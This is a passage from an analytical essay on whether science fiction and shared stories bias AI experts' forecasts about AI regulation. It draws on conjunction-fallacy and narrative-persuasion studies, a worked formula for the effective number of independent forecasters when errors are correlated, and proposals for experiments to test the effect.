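Another test suggests that people more often misjudge the chance of two things both being true when one could cause the other. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students that Mr F. had taken part in a health survey, and asked which was more probable: that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second can't be more probable, but 58% chose it. When the second option was instead that Mr F. had had a heart attack and a different man, Mr G., was over 55, only 29% of a new group chose it. Tversky and Kahneman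 suggested that people first ask how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, and that the answer raises their estimate of both occurring.

Predictions about regulation often include a cause. "The bill passes, start-ups leave, and China takes the lead" may sound more likely than "China takes the lead", though it can't be. Thiel thought older stories left out the cause of the Antichrist's tyranny, so he supplied one, fear of technology. That makes a better story, but a tyranny caused by fear of technology can't be more likely than a tyranny from any cause.

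However, each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question, so none contradicted themselves. Some of those who estimated only the chance of a suspension may not have thought of Poland, where the government had declared martial law seven months earlier. Reading about an invasion would have given them a good reason to raise their estimate. In that case the first group erred by overlooking Poland, and 0.47% may have been the better forecast. Neither event happened in 1983, but that barely helps us judge which of two such low estimates was better. Thiel could likewise say that he had found a route to tyranny that others had overlooked.

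### Getting absorbed in a story

In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) gave students whole stories rather than a sentence about Poland. They measured how absorbed the students became by asking, for example, whether their minds had wandered and whether they could picture the scene.

In three experiments, psychologists had a total of 440 undergraduates read "Murder at the Mall", a story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. They told some readers that it was a news report and others that it was fiction. In one experiment, they told a third group that it was a doctor's dream. These labels made almost no difference to what readers believed afterwards. But across the three experiments, readers who were more absorbed in the story thought stabbings were more common and the world less just, and were keener to restrict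 psychiatric patients' freedom.

Green and Brock also asked some readers to circle anything in the story that seemed false. The more absorbed half circled about 4 passages on average, while the others circled more than 10. This suggests that a gripping story persuades people partly by making them less critical.

In a smaller study of 50 students, beliefs measured several weeks earlier did not predict how absorbed the students became in the story. This counts against the possibility that people who already thought the world violent found the story more absorbing. In their fourth experiment, Green and Brock varied the level of absorption. Students read a story about a boy and his dog starving on an iceberg, where neither can bring himself to kill the other. Some read it as they would for pleasure, while others searched it for words too hard for a ten-year-old. On a 1 to 7 scale of beliefs about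 loyalty and friendship, students who read for pleasure then averaged 4.86, those who searched for hard words 4.65, and those who hadn't read the story 4.50.

Reading the story for pleasure therefore moved beliefs by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, and the students answered soon after reading. In a review of the research since then, Green and Appel (2024) wrote that stories change people "at least temporarily". Markus Appel and Tobias Richter reported in 2007 that the effect can grow, with false claims in a story persuading readers more after two weeks than straight away.

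### Learning false facts

Readers can also pick up specific errors from fiction. For *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio gave students stories containing factual mistakes and then tested their general knowledge. In experiments of this kind, a character might say that St Petersburg is the capital of Russia, and some readers later give that answer in the test.

Marsh and Fazio tried three ways of protecting readers. Warning them that the stories contained errors didn't help, and neither did making the stories easier to read. Asking readers to press a key whenever they noticed an error reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Even when readers had spotted an error, they repeated it about 5% of the time, according to a summary by Dreyer (2013) in *Research Bulletin*.

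Knowing the right answer beforehand doesn't seem to protect readers from a story's errors. In *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013), students repeated errors from a story on questions they had earlier answered correctly, even those they had answered with the highest confidence. The effect was as large for facts they had known as for facts they hadn't.

General claims about how the world works matter more to a forecaster than facts such as Russia's capital. Rapp, Hinze and colleagues tested such claims in *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information* (2013). In a 19-page story, characters discussed topics such as whether seat belts save lives. Each student read a true version of some claims and a false version of others, then judged similar statements as true or false "in everyday life". The 28 students made twice as many wrong judgements after reading false versions as after reading true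 ones. Students did much better in a later experiment that asked them to correct mistakes as they read.

A claim such as "governments never give power back" is more like the claim about seat belts than the one about Russia. But the psychologists chose claims that nearly everyone knew to be true or false, so they could count errors. Claims about government power have no such agreed answers, so it is harder for a reader to notice and correct a false one.

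These experiments don't mean that people generally confuse novels with history. *Memory of fictional information* (2023) proposes that several mental processes, including remembering where information came from, mostly keep fact and fiction apart but still let some fiction influence people's beliefs about the real world.

### People who watch a lot of science fiction

Surveys can cover years of viewing, unlike short experiments. In February 2024, researchers asked 1,015 American adults how often they watched science fiction and how likely they thought people were to develop technologies for copying a human mind into a computer and for making other planets habitable.

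In the survey, people who watched science fiction nearly every day were slightly more likely to expect habitable planets than people who hardly ever watched it. They scored about 0.24 points higher on a scale from 0 to 3, after allowing for differences such as age and education. Frequent viewers were more supportive of copying minds, but there was no clear overall link between how much people watched and whether they expected anyone to succeed in doing it. Viewers who felt more immersed in science fiction tended to think both technologies were more likely.

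Following science news made more difference than watching science fiction. People who followed it very closely scored nearly 0.9 points higher on both technologies than people who didn't follow it at all. News reports can also spread speculative ideas. In 2022, for example, some American newspapers and television channels covered a scientist's claim that people could make Mars habitable.

A survey taken at one time can't show whether watching science fiction causes people to expect these technologies, or whether people who already expect them enjoy the genre more. Other surveys have linked watching science fiction with support for AI in one case and reservations about robots in another, so the genre doesn't seem to shift everyone's views in the same direction.

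### From students to AI experts

Most subjects in these experiments were undergraduates, who had little at stake and answered within about an hour of reading. An AI executive may think about a bill for months, and has lawyers and rivals who will point out mistakes. The Istanbul study is the best evidence that expertise doesn't remove the effect, because its subjects forecast for a living. But most of them were answering questions outside their specialities, and the subjects probably spent only a few minutes on each question.

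*Creating illusions of knowledge* suggests that knowledge alone may not be enough to protect experts. Still, a lawyer who has spent twenty years on export controls differs from a student who can name a capital city, because the lawyer knows many related facts that a false claim would contradict. But most AI researchers are experts on AI and not on government, so on regulation they may be closer to the student than to the lawyer.

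None of the experiments tested the effect of a novel that someone read at fifteen and loved for thirty years. The influence might have faded long ago, or repeated reading and conversations with other fans might have strengthened it. The research shows that stories can change beliefs, even when people know the stories are invented, but the measured changes are mostly small. It doesn't show how much fiction has changed anyone's forecast of a law's effects.

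### Fictional evidence

Most people in AI don't believe *The Terminator* is a prophecy, but Yudkowsky explained in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, how a story could mislead them anyway. He complained that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, people responded by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

He argued that they treat *The Terminator* as though it were a past case. Someone who hears a proposal to build a very intelligent machine objects that this led to nuclear war in the film, in the tone they might use for a war in fourteenth-century Italy. A historical war is evidence because it happened and might have turned out otherwise, but a scriptwriter chose the film's war, so it is no evidence about what machines do.

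Yudkowsky admitted making this mistake himself. Someone had argued to him that connecting computers to brains wouldn't make people much more intelligent, because a character in a Vernor Vinge novel had such a device and wasn't very powerful. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was arguing about a fictional character's injuries.

A second problem is that a novelist has to choose one outcome and fill in the details, while a forecaster can give a 30% chance to one outcome and 20% to another. Yudkowsky parodied a story written like a forecast, in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%. Readers then refer to the whole scenario by a short name, such as "the Matrix", and forget how many separate guesses it contains.

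This is why he thought that even asking "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" was a mistake. A very specific story might start with such long odds against it that evidence would have to double its odds 100 times to make it as likely as not. After 98 doublings the odds would still be four to one against, but a few more would make the story nearly certain. Almost all the evidence is therefore needed just to show that the story deserves attention, and a person who starts with the film gives it that attention without the evidence.

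A famous story also influences which questions people ask. Yudkowsky thought *The Matrix* made people ask who would win a war between humans and machines, rather than what kinds of machine mind are possible. In the debate about regulation, a person who thinks of *Neuromancer* may ask whether the police can stop an AI from escaping, but not how many auditors Illinois will need.

Yudkowsky was writing mainly about people who bring up films in conversation, and he offered anecdotes rather than measurements. Nonfiction can have the same effect. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one academic said the "wonderful stories" in serious books by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom made the dangers of superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this didn't make those dangers the greatest risk.

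### What the stories leave out

For shared stories to bias forecasts about regulation, the stories also have to be wrong about it. Fiction differs from life in some ways, because authors choose events that people will enjoy. Yudkowsky's essay quotes Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. Such an ending may be more probable than a victory over an army of robots, but it would be less fun to watch. In this case, fiction could make people worry too little.

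*Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* analysed 115 fictional AI systems. It cautions that stories written as entertainment contain technical inaccuracies that make them a poor basis for serious discussion, but suggests that they could help researchers understand how people might react to new machines.

The novels that people in AI share distort regulation most clearly by leaving out ordinary lawmaking. Legislators often amend or postpone laws, as they have in New York, Colorado and the EU. Someone who knew about government mainly from these novels might expect a law either to work completely or to fail completely, and underestimate the chance that legislators will change it.

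If fiction has biased people in AI, they should underestimate how often dull things happen, such as partial compliance, a postponed deadline or a company paying a small fine and carrying on. Anyone can test this prediction. Forecasts of ruined start-ups and permanent tyranny fit the pattern, but lobbyists and campaigners would have reasons to exaggerate even without the influence of fiction.

The novels differ on whether restrictions on thinking machines work. If half the field had learned from them that restrictions work and the other half that they don't, their errors on that question would tend to cancel out. Any bias the field shares is therefore more likely to concern what all the books leave out.

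### How a hundred people can count as three

The average of many forecasts is usually more accurate than a single forecast, because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. The improvement is smaller if people tend to make the same mistakes. Statisticians measure this tendency with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 if people's errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

Suppose *n* people make errors of the same typical size, and the average correlation between two people's errors is *r*. If *s*² is the variance of one person's error, the variance of the error in their average forecast is

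*s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

For *m* people whose errors are unrelated, it would be *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions in the group:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With a correlation of 0.3, 100 people are equivalent to about 3.3 independent people (100 ÷ 30.7). The table gives this effective number for groups of different sizes.

| Correlation between errors | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
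|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

If people's errors have a fixed correlation *r* above zero, the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, however many people join. For example, if each person's estimate of the chance that a law will drive companies away is typically wrong by 20 percentage points, and their errors are unrelated, the average of 100 estimates would typically be wrong by 2 points. With a correlation of 0.3, the average would typically be wrong by 11 points, and asking another 900 people would hardly reduce that error.

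Asking different people helps more. If 50 of the 100 came from AI and the other 50 from a group whose errors were unrelated to theirs, the effective number would rise from 3.3 to 6.4, even with a correlation of 0.3 inside each group. Ten people whose errors were all unrelated would have an effective number of 10, higher than either panel.

Finding such people is difficult. Todd found that superforecasters and the public both underestimated how fast AI would progress, so people outside the AI industry can also share errors. Nobody has measured the correlation between AI experts' errors about regulation, and 0.3 is only an illustration.

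### Same books, opposite conclusions

AI experts don't all expect the same future, which counts against the idea that they share a bias. Field (2025) surveyed 111 of them for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two opposed clusters of beliefs. People in one cluster saw AI as a tool that its owners could always turn off, while those in the other expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. When asked how much they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that people generally overstate the risk of catastrophe, safety researchers averaged 1.6, and engineers and researchers in industry averaged 3.6.

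Readers also disagree about what to learn from the same book. Clark cited *Snow Crash* as a future to avoid, but Stross accused Zuckerberg of trying to build its virtual world. If one novel can lead people to opposite conclusions, a legislator who knows what forecasters have read still won't know which way to adjust their forecasts.

This objection is strong against the claim that fiction has made the whole field too frightened or too hopeful, but weaker against the claim that it has hidden some possibilities from everyone. Two people can argue about whether machines or companies will rule the world, and both may be wrong to assume that one of them must. Field's survey can't settle this because none of its nine statements was about regulation. Also, only a tenth of the 1,090 people he invited responded, and they may have had stronger opinions than the rest.

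### What else people in AI share

People's expectations may lead them to love science fiction, rather than the reverse. A teenager who already thinks that technology will transform the world is more likely to pick up a novel in which it does, and more likely to study computing. Green and Brock found that earlier beliefs did not predict how absorbed readers became in a story, but this is only a partial answer because the researchers chose the story, while people outside a laboratory choose what they read.

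People in AI also share training, employers and sources of money. Most of the safety researchers in Field's survey had taken part in the same fellowship in Cambridge, which could explain their agreement without any influence from fiction. The experts least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with ideas from research on AI safety, so differences in technical reading may matter more than differences in the fiction they read. Two executives who hold shares in the same laboratory have the same financial reason to expect the worst from a licensing law.

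Other shared influences also limit the benefit of removing fiction's effect. Suppose the correlation of 0.3 between experts' errors comes from three unrelated sources: 0.12 from training, 0.13 from employers and money, and 0.05 from fiction. If researchers could remove fiction's share, the correlation would fall to 0.25, and 100 experts would be equivalent to about 3.9 independent people instead of 3.3. If fiction were the only thing the experts shared, they would be equivalent to about 17.

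A legislator with limited time would therefore do better to find out who pays her witnesses than which novels they like. But money can't explain every shared assumption. If an academic who owns no AI stock and a founder with billions both overlook the possibility of a dull compromise, shared stories or shared ignorance of how legislatures work would be a better explanation.

### When novels are right

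A belief may be true even if it came from a novel. In 1914 H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free*, in which aircraft destroy cities with "atomic bombs". The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932, and the following year he worked out how a chain reaction might release nuclear energy. He later said that because he had read Wells, he knew what his patent would mean and didn't want it to become public. It would have been foolish to dismiss his fears because they came partly from a novel, since physics also supported them.

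The novel's politics were much less accurate. After Wells's atomic war, the surviving leaders set up a world government. No such government followed the bombs of 1945. Wells had based his weapon on a book about radium by the chemist Frederick Soddy, but he had no comparable science of government to draw on.

Fiction can also suggest possibilities that a base rate would miss. Before 11 September 2001, hijackers had never flown an airliner into an American building, so the base rate was zero. Richard Clarke, who ran counterterrorism at the White House, told the official inquiry into the attacks that he knew of the danger more from Tom Clancy's novels than from intelligence warnings. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but can be "highly misleading" as the main way of judging how probable it is. Clancy's novel could have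 given Clarke a reason to estimate the risk of an attack with an airliner, but no way to tell whether that risk was 1% or 0.001%.

AI solved a famous open problem in mathematics decades before the median researcher had expected. People who took science fiction's clever machines seriously were less wrong about what AI could do than many people, including many academics, who dismissed superintelligence as fiction.

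This is good evidence against dismissing a forecast because it resembles a novel. It is weaker evidence that novelists are good forecasters, because readers remember only the fictional machines that were later built. Asimov's early stories had capable household robots by the end of the twentieth century, but engineers still haven't built many.

People who imagine future machines accurately may still be wrong about governments. Kokotajlo wrote his 2021 forecast as a story, and its technical predictions have held up much better than its political ones. The same is true of Wells's novel. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they are a reason to judge a story's technical and political predictions separately.

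### "Science fiction" as an insult

In the debate over AI policy, people often call a forecast "science fiction" to avoid answering it. Opponents of SB 1047 applied the phrase to the bill's supporters. An essay in City Journal, published by the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, used it against *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which AI may wipe out humanity by 2030. The essay called the scenario a "doomsday thriller", attributed its forecast to "severe mental illness" and concluded that science fiction "is no foundation for serious policymaking".

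The magazine's insults contained no testable predictions, but it also argued that research in every field eventually produces smaller returns and that AI progress was already slowing. Readers could check this argument, and events have proved the claim about a slowdown wrong.

The criticism has some merit. *AI 2027* is a detailed story, and the Istanbul experiment suggests that readers may find its ending more likely because each step seems to cause the next. But the same is true of a warning that a bill will pass, start-ups will leave and China will win. That warning is also a chain of events that hasn't happened, yet critics of regulation rarely call it science fiction. *AI 2027* gives dates, which makes it easier to score than most of the industry's warnings.

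A listener can ignore the style of such a forecast and judge it step by step, as with Thiel's argument about tyranny. If a critic can't name a step that seems improbable, calling the forecast science fiction gives no reason to doubt it.

### Two studies that could settle it

An experiment modeled on Field's survey could test whether a story changes experts' forecasts about regulation. Field randomly assigned each expert one of four readings, including a vivid scenario of the near future and a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. The experts rated the same statements before and after reading.

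For regulation, researchers could recruit people who build AI, run AI companies or work on AI policy, and randomly give each of them one of four texts:

- a short story in which an agency that licenses AI becomes tyrannical
- a plain list of the same events
- an equally gripping story in which legislators find faults in an AI law and repair them
- a story that has nothing to do with AI

Everyone would answer the same questions before reading, straight afterwards and three months later. The questions should be ones that events will settle, such as whether Illinois will amend its AI safety law by the end of 2028. Comparing the story about tyranny with the plain list would answer the question the Istanbul study left open. If the two texts changed forecasts equally, readers were responding to a possibility they hadn't considered. If the story changed them more, the extra change came from the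 way it was told.

If experts' forecasts typically varied by 20 percentage points and a story shifted them by 5, the experiment would need about 1,000 experts, 250 in each of four groups, to have a good chance of detecting the shift. If only a tenth of those invited took part, as in Field's survey, the researchers would have to invite 10,000. Asking the same people before and after the story would reduce the number somewhat.

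Even a clear result would show only the effect of reading one short story. To find out whether years of reading matter, the organisers of a forecasting panel such as LEAP could ask its members what fiction they had read and when, along with their training, employers and investments. The organisers would have to ask before members made any forecasts, so that members couldn't adjust their answers about reading to fit. The members would then forecast the effects of dozens of AI laws, and the organisers would score each forecast once the law's effects were known.

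A panel of 300 people contains 44,850 pairs. Researchers could compare pairs who had read many of the same books with pairs who hadn't, matching them as closely as possible for training, employer and financial interests. If the average correlation between prediction errors were 0.30 for pairs with shared reading and 0.29 for the others, fiction would hardly matter. If the second figure were 0.15, shared reading, or something closely associated with it, would account for half of the correlation in the first group. They could also check whether keen science fiction readers were especially likely to underestimate the chance of dull outcomes such as amendments and delays.

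The panel would take years, because laws work slowly and one recession could affect the results of many at once. It also couldn't fully separate the effect of books from the personality of the people who choose them, so the experiment is needed too. But if people who read the same novels were no more alike in their mistakes than people who didn't, critics would have little reason to blame those novels for the field's forecasts, even if the experiment showed that a story can briefly change an expert's mind.
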